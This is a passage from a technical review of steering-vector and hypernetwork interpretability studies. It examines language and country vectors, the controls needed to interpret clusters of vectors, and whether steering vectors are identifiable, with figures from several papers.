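With ten directions, the model solved more problems but often answered in the wrong language. The single direction improved the combined score by 1.60 points. Only three of the 37 configurations improved that score, and Punglia and colleagues chose the best one on the same problems they used to score it, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems. None of the 37 used the random or unlabelled-PCA subspaces, so a subspace unrelated to language might have had a similar effect.

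Giving the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese, while leaving each problem in its own language, raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 3.42 points, averaged over nine other languages, without any change to the activations. It also cut the share of answers in the right language by 95 points. A higher score after removing a "language component" may therefore mean only that the model has switched to a language in which it does better.

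### Country vectors

The clearest steering results for countries come from *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026). Said and Shock wrote 200 pairs of English sentences for each of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. One pair contrasts Yoruba men in an agbada, an embroidered robe, with Western men in a tuxedo. Each country's vector is the average activation for its sentences minus the average for their Western counterparts, scaled to length 1. Said and Shock added the vector at layer 24 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B, a layer they chose in a pilot with Nigeria alone.

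The test for each vector used 40 prompts that don't name a target country, with five responses to each. A response counted for a country if either a keyword list or a language model judge assigned it to that country. When asked for the nickname of "this country's" national football team, the model without steering named Australia's Socceroos. At strength 50, the vectors for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa produced the correct nicknames, which are the Super Eagles, the Black Stars, the Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana.

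| Vector | Best strength | Responses about the target country | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 40 | 89% | 8% |
| South Africa | 40 | 79% | 8% |
| Ghana | 50 | 71% | 4% |
| Kenya | 50 | 68% | 5% |

The baseline pools five random vectors of the same length at the same layer. It rules out the possibility that any strong enough push produces African content. The random vectors also damaged the text more. About 85% of their outputs at strength 50 passed a simple check for length and repetition, compared with 100% for the country vectors. Requiring both scorers to agree lowers the best rates for the country vectors to between 44% and 62%. Said and Shock chose the best strength using the same prompts they report results on, so the rates are somewhat inflated.

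Testing whether a country vector is specific to its country requires checking how often it produces content about the other countries, which a comparison with a random vector can't show. At strength 30, the Ghana vector produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of responses and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. Ghanaian content was clearly more common only at higher strengths. At strength 50, it appeared in 71% of responses, compared with 15.0% for Nigerian content. The Nigeria vector produced Ghanaian content in 10.5% of responses at strength 50.

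One possible explanation is that Said and Shock built both vectors by subtracting a Western average, so both include whatever Ghanaian and Nigerian sentences have in common that Western ones lack. At moderate strength, this common part might steer the model toward West African responses, which are Nigerian by default. The part specific to Ghana would then have to overcome that default. If the logarithm of the ratio of Ghanaian to Nigerian responses rises linearly with strength, then the ratios of about 1 at strength 30 and 4.7 at strength 50 imply that the model would be about ten times as likely to choose Nigeria without steering. Testing this assumption would require the full set of strengths, not just these two. Subtracting the Nigerian average instead of the Western one would remove the common part.

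Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a different method and found a similar overlap between neighbouring countries. They collected 4,334 statements about the cultures of 22 countries and removed the country names. They first trained a linear classifier to identify each statement's country from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. It reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. F1 combines the share of a country's statements that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that country that are right, and macro-F1 is the average over countries. The score was above 30% at every layer and higher in later ones.

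The classifier could not have scored perfectly, because some statements fit several countries, such as one about tea being popular, and the labels England and Scotland overlap with the United Kingdom. A statement about sumo, however, is easy to link to Japan even if it doesn't name the country. The classifier shows that activations contain enough information to guess the country, but this information could come from the model recognising dishes, festivals and place names.

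Khanuja and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to find what countries have in common. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared features for Asian ethnicity and Chinese places. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. A feature for tea responded to 18 of the 22 countries. Other features were specific to one country, such as those for Indian cuisine or Japanese government.

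Khanuja and colleagues combine these features into a steering vector for each country. They subtract the average feature values of the other 21 countries from the country's own, then convert the difference back into an activation. On Gemma-2-9B, two language model judges compared steered answers with answers to a prompt containing "I am from" and the country's name. The judges rated the steered answer more faithful to the culture in 48% of cases and the prompted answer in 24%, and rated the rest as ties. The comparison probably favours steering, because Khanuja and colleagues had set each country's steering strength to the lowest value that beat this kind of prompt on average.

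Results differed widely between countries. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, while for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt named Egypt, adding the Egypt vector won 13 comparisons and lost 5 against the prompt alone. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vector contains relevant cultural knowledge but doesn't identify Egypt well enough by itself. Steering towards Japan also made responses more similar to the profiles of South Korea and China. Like the Ghana vector, these vectors seem to move the model towards a region as well as a country.

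### Whether country and language come apart

All these country vectors come from English text. If a model represented the country separately from the language, the same contrast between places should give the same vector in any language. A separate experiment by Said and Shock on Gemma 4 tests this. They took 1,628 English sentences about African and Western cities, languages, foods and landmarks, and had a language model translate them into nine African languages, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for the Western sentences from the average for the African ones.

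The direction depended strongly on the language of the text. At layer 19, the Danish vector was 26 degrees from the English one, the Swahili vector 75 degrees and the Zulu vector 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. Noise in the averages is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences, because the vectors from different African languages were similar to one another (mean cosine 0.746). They were less similar to the Danish, Finnish and Quechua vectors (mean cosine 0.345). So Gemma doesn't seem to use one direction for "African rather than Western" in all languages, at least at this layer. Translation errors could also contribute to the differences, since no human checked the translations.

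The regional pattern spans language families, whereas the vectors in *CLaS-Bench* clustered by family. At layer 19, vectors from the Niger-Congo languages had a mean cosine of 0.757 with one another and 0.767 with those from the Afro-Asiatic languages, so family made no difference overall. Family did have an effect within Nigeria, where the vectors for Yoruba and Igbo, both Niger-Congo languages, were more similar to each other than to those for Afro-Asiatic Hausa at eleven of the twelve layers tested, though the gap at layer 19 was only about 0.08. The two studies are compatible because Gurgurov and colleagues compared vectors for the languages themselves, while Said and Shock compared vectors for one contrast in content within each language. Evidence for the regional pattern beyond Gemma is weak. In Aya Expanse 32B, with five African languages and only Finnish for comparison, the pattern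 passed Said and Shock's significance threshold at just two of eleven layers.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, directly compared a language vector and a local vector in the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B. Their English vector is the average difference between the activations for a question in English and for the same question in another language. The local vector comes from comparing, within one language, a question that names a place, such as "What is the emergency number in Greece?", with the same question without the place. Each vector therefore leaves out most of what the other is meant to change.

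The two vectors were closely aligned in the shallower layers and nearly perpendicular in the deeper ones, coming closest to perpendicular at layer 28. Han and colleagues conclude that steering in deeper layers can make answers more local with little effect on knowledge that should be the same everywhere. The early alignment is more surprising than the near-perpendicular angle, since there is no obvious reason why moving towards English should resemble adding a local context. The local vector also includes the effect of naming any place at all, and the two vectors come from different sets of questions.

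Steering gives some support for the separation, although the effects were small. On a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions in seven languages, adding the local vector at a middle layer raised accuracy on culture-specific questions from 46.90% to 48.12% and lowered it on universal ones from 59.74% to 59.60%. Adding the English vector instead lowered accuracy on culture-specific questions to 46.45% and raised it on universal ones to 59.90%. When Han and colleagues varied the layer, the English vector worked best at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28, where it improved the cultural answers without worsening the universal ones.

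In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the cultural knowledge of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct using only language vectors. The task is a public competition with questions such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. For each language, they averaged the activations for up to 1,000 sentences, subtracted the average for sentences in all the other languages, and added the result to the model's activations. If steering towards Spanish also brought out knowledge about Mexico, this would suggest that language and country are hard to separate.

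Steering changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points for individual combinations of language and region, and fell for others. The system's official score of 86.96% doesn't show a benefit from steering, because the prompt also named the region. Naming the region leaves less information for a vector to add, so the small effect isn't strong evidence that the model represents language and country separately. Several regions also shared one vector, because the source of the sentences didn't distinguish regional varieties of some languages. A single Spanish vector, for example, can't indicate whether a question is about Mexico or Ecuador.

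Al Ghussin and colleagues compared these language vectors with random ones, whose effects stayed closer to zero. They conclude that random disturbance doesn't fully explain the language vectors' effects. But the comparison has two weaknesses. They averaged the random effects over four draws, which by itself halves the spread if the draws are independent. They also scaled the random vectors to length 1, while their equations don't scale the language vectors. Kang and colleagues needed strengths of 40 to 80 to switch languages with vectors of length 1 in smaller Qwen2.5 models, so a random vector of length 1 may have been too short to have any effect.

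The studies also disagree about the best layer for steering:

| Study | Vector | Model | Best or chosen layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Language | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | 6 | 19% |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues | Language, for cultural questions | Qwen2.5-72B, 80 layers | 2 to 8, depending on task and prompt | 3–10% |
| Han and colleagues | English | Gemma 3 12B, 48 layers | 20 | 42% |
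| Han and colleagues | Local context | Gemma 3 12B, 48 layers | 28 | 58% |
| Said and Shock | Country | Gemma 4 31B, 60 layers | 24 | 40% |

Language vectors mostly worked best at earlier layers than country or local vectors, but the studies differed in their models, tasks and the layers they tested. Only Han and colleagues compared both kinds in one model, and they matched each language with a single country, such as Korean with South Korea. None of the studies computed both kinds of vector from one set of examples that paired every language with every country.

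## Other explanations of a cluster, and the control for each

The vectors from a hypernetwork can form one group per attribute even if the target model doesn't separate the attributes. The wording of the instruction, the training objective, the form of the answers and correlations between attributes can all produce groups, and the plot may look much the same in each case. Most experiments that can distinguish these causes change one thing and retrain the hypernetwork.

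### The wording of the instruction

HyperDAS embeds each token of the instruction using the target model's embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per token. The instructions for country and language are therefore different inputs, and almost any network, even an untrained one, gives different outputs for different inputs. PCA subtracts what all the vectors have in common, so a one-word difference between instructions can produce clearly separate groups, as long as vectors with the same instruction differ less from one another than from vectors with the other instruction.

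One check, which requires no training, is to plot vectors from the untrained hypernetwork in the same way. If the six groups already appear there, finding them again after training is not evidence about Llama3-8B. The distances between the groups could still be informative if training changed them.

The words may also explain which groups lie close together. "Latitude" and "longitude" occur in similar texts, so their embeddings are probably similar, which could explain why Sun and colleagues found similar reflection vectors for the two. One test is to replace the attribute names with arbitrary codes, such as "K7" and "Q2", that are about equally similar to one another, and train again. The vectors will still form groups, because the codes are also different inputs, so the test compares the distances between groups. If latitude and longitude are still the closest pair, their closeness comes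 from the task or the target model, but if they are no closer than other pairs, it came from the words. The test needs several random assignments of codes, in case two codes happen to be alike.

One ablation by Sun and colleagues is close to an arbitrary-code control. They replaced the encoded instruction with a vector from a lookup table, which removes the words. Cause fell to 15.1% and Iso to 46.9%, and they don't report how the resulting reflection vectors were arranged. The low scores probably come more from difficulty in training than from losing the words' meaning, because a table with one entry per attribute could in principle do the same job as the variant without cross-attention, which scored much higher. The control should therefore keep the transformer and change only the words.

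Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, ran an arbitrary-code control on a related system. They trained a small network that takes a vector describing a relation, such as "number plus 6", and outputs a matrix. Applying this matrix to the language model's vector for 13 should make the language model output 19. When they replaced the descriptions with random vectors, the network still memorised its training examples perfectly, but it did far worse on number pairs it hadn't been trained on. A version of HyperDAS trained with arbitrary codes could likewise fit its training data without learning anything general, so its vectors should come from cities that weren't in that data.

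Paraphrases can also test whether wording explains the clusters. This control involves training with several descriptions of each attribute, then producing vectors for descriptions absent from training. For country, these could include "the state whose passport most residents hold", which avoids "country" and its closest synonyms. If the new vectors join the group for their attribute, no single word is responsible for the group. If they group by phrasing, the wording explanation is right. However, a hypernetwork that has learned which phrases mean the same thing would also group the vectors by attribute, even if the target model mixed the attributes together. This matters especially for HyperSteer, whose hypernetwork starts as a copy of a language model and so can recognise synonyms before training.

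One can test whether the target model contributes anything by giving it random weights and training the hypernetwork again. Random weights don't encode the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, so RAVEL's labels no longer apply. The random model's outputs can serve as labels instead. The token it outputs after "Tokyo is in the country of" then becomes the answer that a swap from Tokyo should produce. If the vectors cluster as tightly as they do for the trained Llama3-8B, the clusters don't depend on what the model learned about cities. Weaker clusters are harder to interpret, because the hypernetwork may have failed to learn the task.

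Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the open Pythia language models and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, both on how accurately they reconstructed activations and on how well an automatic procedure could explain them. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend randomised baselines as a routine part of such work. They studied sparse autoencoders rather than trained interventions, but Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS can manipulate wide random networks.

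### What the training objective requires

With the base prompt "Paris is in the country of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city", the correct answer after the swap is "Japan" if the instruction names the country and "France" if it names the language. If the hypernetwork chose the same tokens and the same subspace for both instructions, Llama3-8B would give the same answer to both, which would be wrong for one of them.

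The objective penalises identical interventions, whatever the target model. Different vectors for different attributes are an obvious way to avoid the penalty, so finding them after training is no surprise. The Cause and Iso scores measure whether the interventions work on new examples, which the objective doesn't guarantee.

The simplest control shuffles the instructions among the training examples but not the labels. The instruction then carries no information about the correct answer, so the objective no longer favours different vectors for different instructions. Any groups that remain come from the wording of the instructions. If the groups disappear, they depended on the objective, but this doesn't show that the target model represents the attributes separately.

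A stricter control keeps the labels consistent but makes them meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Their main example was predicting the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising which word has which tag.

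Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the control task shows that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a model represents something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

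The hypernetwork in HyperDAS has eight transformer layers and can use activations from every layer of the target model, so it has far more capacity to memorise than these probes. Sun and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but their training data covered 3,552 cities, the number in all of RAVEL. All 3,374 test cities had therefore appeared in training, so the test would not have revealed whether the hypernetwork had memorised them.

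A control task for HyperDAS could assign each source city a random country. If Tokyo were assigned Peru, a swap from Tokyo should make the model answer "Peru". Nothing in Tokyo's activation favours that answer, so any success would come from what the hypernetwork memorised and injected. The equivalent of selectivity would be the Cause score for the true countries minus the score for the random ones.

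One control for the clusters is to invent two attributes, A and B, and flip a coin for each base city to decide which one means the country and which the language. For Paris, A could mean the country and B the language, and for Vienna the reverse. Each invented attribute has a fixed meaning for each city and uses ordinary answers, but the target model is unlikely to have a subspace for it. If the vectors form A and B groups as tidy as the original country and language groups, then tidy groups only reflect the instructions and the objective. If the vectors instead group by whether the swap has to change a country or a language, with both A and B vectors in each group, then the hypernetwork needs different vectors for real countries and real languages, which is better evidence that the distinction exists in the target model. The experiment requires cross-attention, since without it the vector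 can't depend on the city.

### The form of the answer

Vectors could also cluster by the kind of answer they have to produce. Latitude and longitude are the obvious example, because their answers have the same form. Huang and colleagues call them the least correlated of the three pairs they compare. If Llama3-8B uses the same directions to represent the digits of both coordinates, the similarity of the vectors does show something about the target model, but about how it represents numbers rather than places.

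The benchmark's results make it unlikely that the wording is the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues tested five supervised methods on Llama2-7B, including DAS and a version of DAS also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged. None of the five receives the attribute's name as text, yet with all of them latitude was hard to separate from longitude, and country from language. Language and continent could be separated. A shared form may explain the difficulty with latitude and longitude, but the answers for country and language are different words, so that pair needs another explanation.

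Overlapping answers can also make attributes look entangled. In RAVEL, the timezone of Paris is "Europe/Paris", which begins with the name of the continent. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent subspace found by DAS, the timezone also changed in 62% of cases. The overlap alone would explain some of these changes, because a model that now places Paris in Asia is more likely to begin the timezone with "Asia".

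The main experiment by Christ and colleagues asks a similar question about relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. Earlier work had found that a simple function can often stand in for the later layers of a language model:

f(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the model's vector for the subject, such as a landmark, and W and b are a matrix and a vector estimated for one relation. The model's output layer turns f(s) into a token, and the function's score is the share of subjects for which that token is the correct first token of the answer. Christ and colleagues call such a function a decoder. They applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation, first with 47 relations and then with 79, mostly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

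Decoders for the country of a landmark, a food or a city could often replace one another, whereas each would work only for its own subjects if every relation had its own mechanism. The scores formed blocks of such interchangeable decoders, with the same structure in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that decoders extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than specific relations. A cluster of country vectors for cities could therefore reflect a property that the model also uses for foods and landmarks.

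But all the relations they built for the country group have country names as answers, so the block could reflect a shared meaning, a shared set of answers or both. Three other results help to separate these:

- The gender relations all have "woman" or "man" as the answer, but they split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for names such as those of actors. Sharing a set of answers is therefore not enough to put relations in one block.
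- The decoder for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. A decoder can thus succeed on a relation that has little to do with its own.
- The age relations formed no block. Their answers range from young animals to birth years, and a decoder that outputs "lamb" can't score on a question about a year, even if the model represents both through a common idea of age.

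The last result shows that the method can detect a shared property only when the answers overlap. Scores within a block also need a baseline. Decoders for three gender relations scored about 0.65 on one another's subjects, but with two possible answers, always giving the more common one is right at least half the time.

For cities, the control is to vary meaning and form separately:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
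|---|---|---|
| **Same form** | Country name, requested in two ways | Latitude and longitude in degrees |
| **Different form** | Country as "Japan" and as "JP" | Country name and latitude |

If form determines the groups, the latitude vectors will be closer to the longitude vectors than the "Japan" vectors are to the "JP" vectors; if meaning determines them, the "Japan" and "JP" vectors will be the closer pair. All the instructions should use arbitrary codes, because similar wording could otherwise decide the result. Latitude and longitude share a topic as well as a form, so it would also help to test a third numerical attribute, such as the year a city was founded. If the founding-year vectors join the latitude and longitude group, the likely reason is that all three attributes are numbers; otherwise, the group has more to do with coordinates.

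### Attributes that go together in the world

Two cities in different countries usually also differ in language, and often in continent, so it is hard to tell what a swap has changed. Suppose we swap the language subspace from Tokyo into Paris, and the model then answers that Paris is in Japan. The language subspace may also contain the country, or it may contain only the language, with later layers inferring Japan from Japanese. Huang and colleagues call such side effects between entangled attributes "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

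Pairs of cities that share only one of the two attributes can distinguish these cases. Bogotá and Lima are in different countries, but the main language in both is Spanish. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but the main language is French in Geneva and German in Zurich.

| Subspace swapped | Base city | Source city | Question | Answer if the subspace contains only its own attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
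| Language | Bogotá | Lima | Country | Colombia |
| Language | Geneva | Zurich | Language | German |
| Country | Geneva | Zurich | Language | French |
| Country | Bogotá | Lima | Country | Peru |

If swapping the language subspace from Lima into Bogotá changes the answer to "Peru", the subspace must contain information that identifies the country or the city. The model can't have inferred Peru from the language, because the language was Spanish before and after. If the answer stays "Colombia", the intervention may have had no effect, so swapping the same subspace from Zurich into Geneva has to show that it can change the language. The country subspace needs the same two checks, with the roles of the city pairs reversed.

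Crossed pairs also help compare the vectors themselves, because HyperDAS can adapt its vectors to the pair of cities. A researcher can check whether the country vectors for Bogotá and Lima are more similar to the country vectors for Paris and Tokyo than to the language vectors for Geneva and Zurich.

This approach works only partly for country and continent, because in RAVEL a city's country determines its continent. RAVEL has pairs of cities in different countries on the same continent, such as Bogotá and Lima, but no pairs in the same country on different continents. Researchers can therefore show that changing the country leaves the continent unchanged, but they can't test the continent subspace on cities that share a country.

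### Starting weights and prompt templates

Vectors trained from the same random starting point can stay similar because training moved them only a short way. If each attribute has its own starting point, the clusters may therefore reflect the starting points rather than the attributes. The control is to train every attribute from every starting point, for example six attributes from each of five starting points, and check whether the vectors group by attribute or by starting point. For a hypernetwork, this requires several complete training runs.

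A pretrained hypernetwork already represents a phrase about legal terminology differently from one about Java interfaces, so the clusters may come partly from pretraining. Training the hypernetwork from random weights instead would show how much. Sun and colleagues compared a hypernetwork that started with random weights to one that started with Llama3-8B's weights, and found no significant difference in training loss. The starting weights mattered more in a small test of HyperSteer with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where Sun, Baskaran and colleagues got a steering score on unfamiliar concepts of 0.623 with pretrained weights and 0.582 with random ones. Neither team reports whether the starting weights affected the clusters.

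Prompt templates can have a similar effect. In the RAVEL examples where the answer should change, the base prompt always asks for the targeted attribute, so the words left visible by the mask could differ systematically between questions about countries and questions about languages. The control is to give the hypernetwork the same prompt pairs with each of the six instructions. If the clusters disappear, the templates or the choice of cities produced them. If they remain, the instruction is responsible, and the controls for its wording become important.

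### Keeping only the successful cases

The PCA plot of reflection vectors shows only examples in which the model answered correctly after the intervention. This could make the groups look more clearly separated than they are. For example, a country vector that lies among the language vectors may well change the language instead of the country. The answer would then be wrong, and the plot would omit that vector. Based on the average scores for cities, the filter removed about 29% of the examples in which the answer should change and 6% of those in which it should not.

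In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and for the final analysis "double dipping", and show how much it can distort a result. They trained a classifier on brain scans of people judging pictures, to identify which kind of object a person saw and which of two tasks the person was doing. They used all the data to select the points in the brain that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half. The classifier identified both the object category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

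The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. Once the selection was independent of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The flawed analysis had therefore created the task effect and exaggerated the category effect, and readers could not have told which was which from its output. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

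Choosing only successful interventions is a milder form of selection, because it selects vectors for success rather than for closeness to their group. Its effect is easy to measure by plotting every vector and marking the failures. If the failures lie in their own groups along with the successes, the filter made little difference. If they lie between groups or in the wrong one, the filter made the plot tidier, but the result would also link a vector's position to its effect. The average cosines seem to avoid this problem, because Sun and colleagues say they drew those vectors from all test examples.

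Huang and colleagues generally keep only the questions that the target model answers correctly before any intervention. This filter restricts the conclusions to facts the model knows, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't favour interventions that produce clear clusters. Choosing a layer or a subspace size because its plot looks clearest does favour them. The control is to make that choice on one set of cities and training runs and measure the clusters on another.

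### Many vectors from one description

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related observations as independent. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of a neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%. Vectors from the same training run, or from the same description of an attribute, are also related observations.

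If all thousand country vectors come from the instruction "Localize the country of the city", they show how the hypernetwork handles a thousand cities but only one description of countries. The attribute and its wording are then completely confounded, and adding more cities cannot separate them. The same applies to the 2,500 HyperSteer vectors, which come from ten descriptions. With five independently written descriptions per attribute, one can average the vectors for each description and compare the 30 averages. A permutation test should then shuffle whole descriptions between attributes.

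### Which controls the published analyses ran

*HyperDAS* reports none of the controls for wording or for the training objective in its main text or appendix. *HyperSteer* doesn't report them either.

| Control | HyperDAS | HyperSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes | None reported; the lookup table is the nearest | None reported |
| Paraphrases | None reported | None reported |
| Target model with random weights | None reported | None reported |
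| Shuffled or invented attributes | None reported | None reported |
| Same form, different meaning | Cosines for latitude and longitude only | None reported |
| Cities that differ in only one of two attributes | None reported | Not applicable |
| Different starting weights | Compared by training loss | Compared by steering score |
| Failed cases included | Not in the PCA plot | No filter reported |

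A researcher with a trained hypernetwork could close several of these gaps without new training by submitting paraphrased instructions, using the same prompts for every attribute, testing pairs such as Bogotá and Lima, and plotting the failures along with the successes.

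## Different vectors that have the same effect

Training finds one vector that produces the intended effect, but other vectors may produce it equally well. If these point in different directions, a vector's position in a plot depends partly on which one training happened to find. The controls for wording, answers and correlated attributes don't remove this ambiguity, because it can arise even with perfectly balanced data.

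### When two vectors are equivalent

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call two steering vectors v and v′ observationally equivalent if exchanging them never changes the model's output:

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′) for every prompt x and every strength α

Here F stands for all the layers after the steered one. A vector is identifiable if it has no equivalents apart from rescaled copies of itself. Rescaled copies don't count because 3v applied at a third of the strength has the same effect as v.

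The more serious ambiguity comes from directions that the later layers ignore. For small changes to an activation, those layers behave approximately like a matrix J, the Jacobian, which records how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the output without steering. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding v₀ to a steering vector leaves the approximate output unchanged.

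Suppose an activation has two numbers, the only output is the log-odds of "Japan" over "France", and J = (1, 1). The steering vectors (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all raise the log-odds by 2. They differ only by multiples of (1, −1), which J maps to 0. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular, and (0, 2) and (5, −3) point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.51.

Not every vector has a perpendicular vector with the same effect. The vector (2, 0) does, because it is the sum of (1, 1), which produces the whole effect, and (1, −1), which has no effect. But the only vectors perpendicular to (1, 1) are multiples of (1, −1), so none of them has the same effect as (1, 1).

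It is unclear how large the null space is in a real model. A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so J could in principle have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 of 4,096 directions have a noticeable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, they based these estimates on activations from 200 prompts, not on J. Two hundred activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, so the estimates were bound to be low. The later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary.

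### Adding a random perpendicular vector

To test equivalence in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of prompts for each vector. They added a random perpendicular vector v⊥ to each vector v, then compared the text the models wrote when steered with v and with v + v⊥, using 100 new prompts and ten responses per prompt. They scored each response from 0 to 1 using word lists and stylistic features.

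Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. The table gives averages over ten choices of v⊥.

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d, v against the sum | Correlation of scores | Effect of v⊥ alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
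| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

Venkatesh and Kurapath say the small differences confirm that the vectors are equivalent, but the last column makes this doubtful. A vector in the null space has no effect by itself, so v⊥ alone should have left the text as it was without steering, but it did about as well as v. Most likely, the percentages compare raw scores, and neither vector changed those scores much. The score of unsteered text would show whether this is right, but the published table doesn't include it.

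Another weakness of the design is that the new vector may have stayed close to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the amount of v⊥ so that the sum of v and v⊥ was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector to v always makes it longer, so the added part must have been small unless they shortened the sum afterwards. If the sum was 10% longer than v, for example, its cosine similarity with v was still 0.91.

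In the paper's other measurements, perpendicular vectors as long as v shifted the output scores 54–105% as much as v did, so they clearly affected the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath's explanation is that a random vector changes the scores of many tokens in no consistent direction, so the text becomes neither more nor less formal. That is plausible, but it means the output changes and only the measured trait stays the same, which is a much weaker equivalence than their definition requires.

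### What would single out one vector

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions, any of which could make a vector identifiable up to its scale:

- The underlying traits vary independently and don't follow a bell curve, so independent component analysis can separate them.
- The true vector has very few non-zero entries, and the researcher looks for the sparsest vector that fits.
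- The researcher observes the trait across prompts, models or layers in which accidental correlations change but the real effect doesn't.
- The vectors at successive layers are related in a way that the researcher knows or can estimate.

Independence is a poor assumption for country and language, because a city's country usually predicts its language. Sparsity is also doubtful, at least in the original coordinates, because a single coordinate helps represent many concepts.

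Varying the prompts is more promising for cities. Suppose the two-number example has a second prompt that asks for the language, with J = (1, −1), and the country vector should not change the answer to it. The vector must then satisfy both v₁ + v₂ = 2 and v₁ − v₂ = 0, and only (1, 1) does. However, more prompts help only if they have different null spaces. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that if every prompt has the same null space, no amount of data will select one vector. They leave a full test of the four conditions to future work.

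### More than 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher searched for perpendicular vectors with the same effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose activations have 2,048 numbers. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. It came from an unsupervised method that looks for vectors with a large effect on the activations at layer 16.

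The researcher then trained a new vector to reproduce the first one's average layer-16 activation on a single prompt. After each training step, he or she projected out any component along the earlier vectors. Repeating this gave 1,558 mutually perpendicular vectors before later ones shrank to zero.

Hundreds of the vectors made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript, and they had the same effect on other prompts. Judging by the responses, the vectors began to work less well in the high 800s. From about the 1,030th vector, most responses contained no code, and from about the 1,300th, most were refusals, the model's normal response to the training prompt. Measured by how closely the next-token probabilities matched those under the first vector, the decline began earlier, at around the 700th.

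The new vectors had a length of about 20, almost three times that of the original. When the researcher scaled some of them down to 7, they no longer produced code. Because they are so long, the new vectors may push activations into a region that the model never reaches by itself. Another possible explanation is that the model stores a common concept like code in several directions, although the researcher doubted that it would need 800.

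One reply was that every vector contains a small part of a single underlying code direction, d. The squared cosines between d and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors share d equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. A vector of length 20 then has a component of about 0.7 along d. If this explanation is right, a vector of length 0.7, a tenth of the original's length, should be enough to make the model write code. One could look for it by training a vector for code with a penalty on length.

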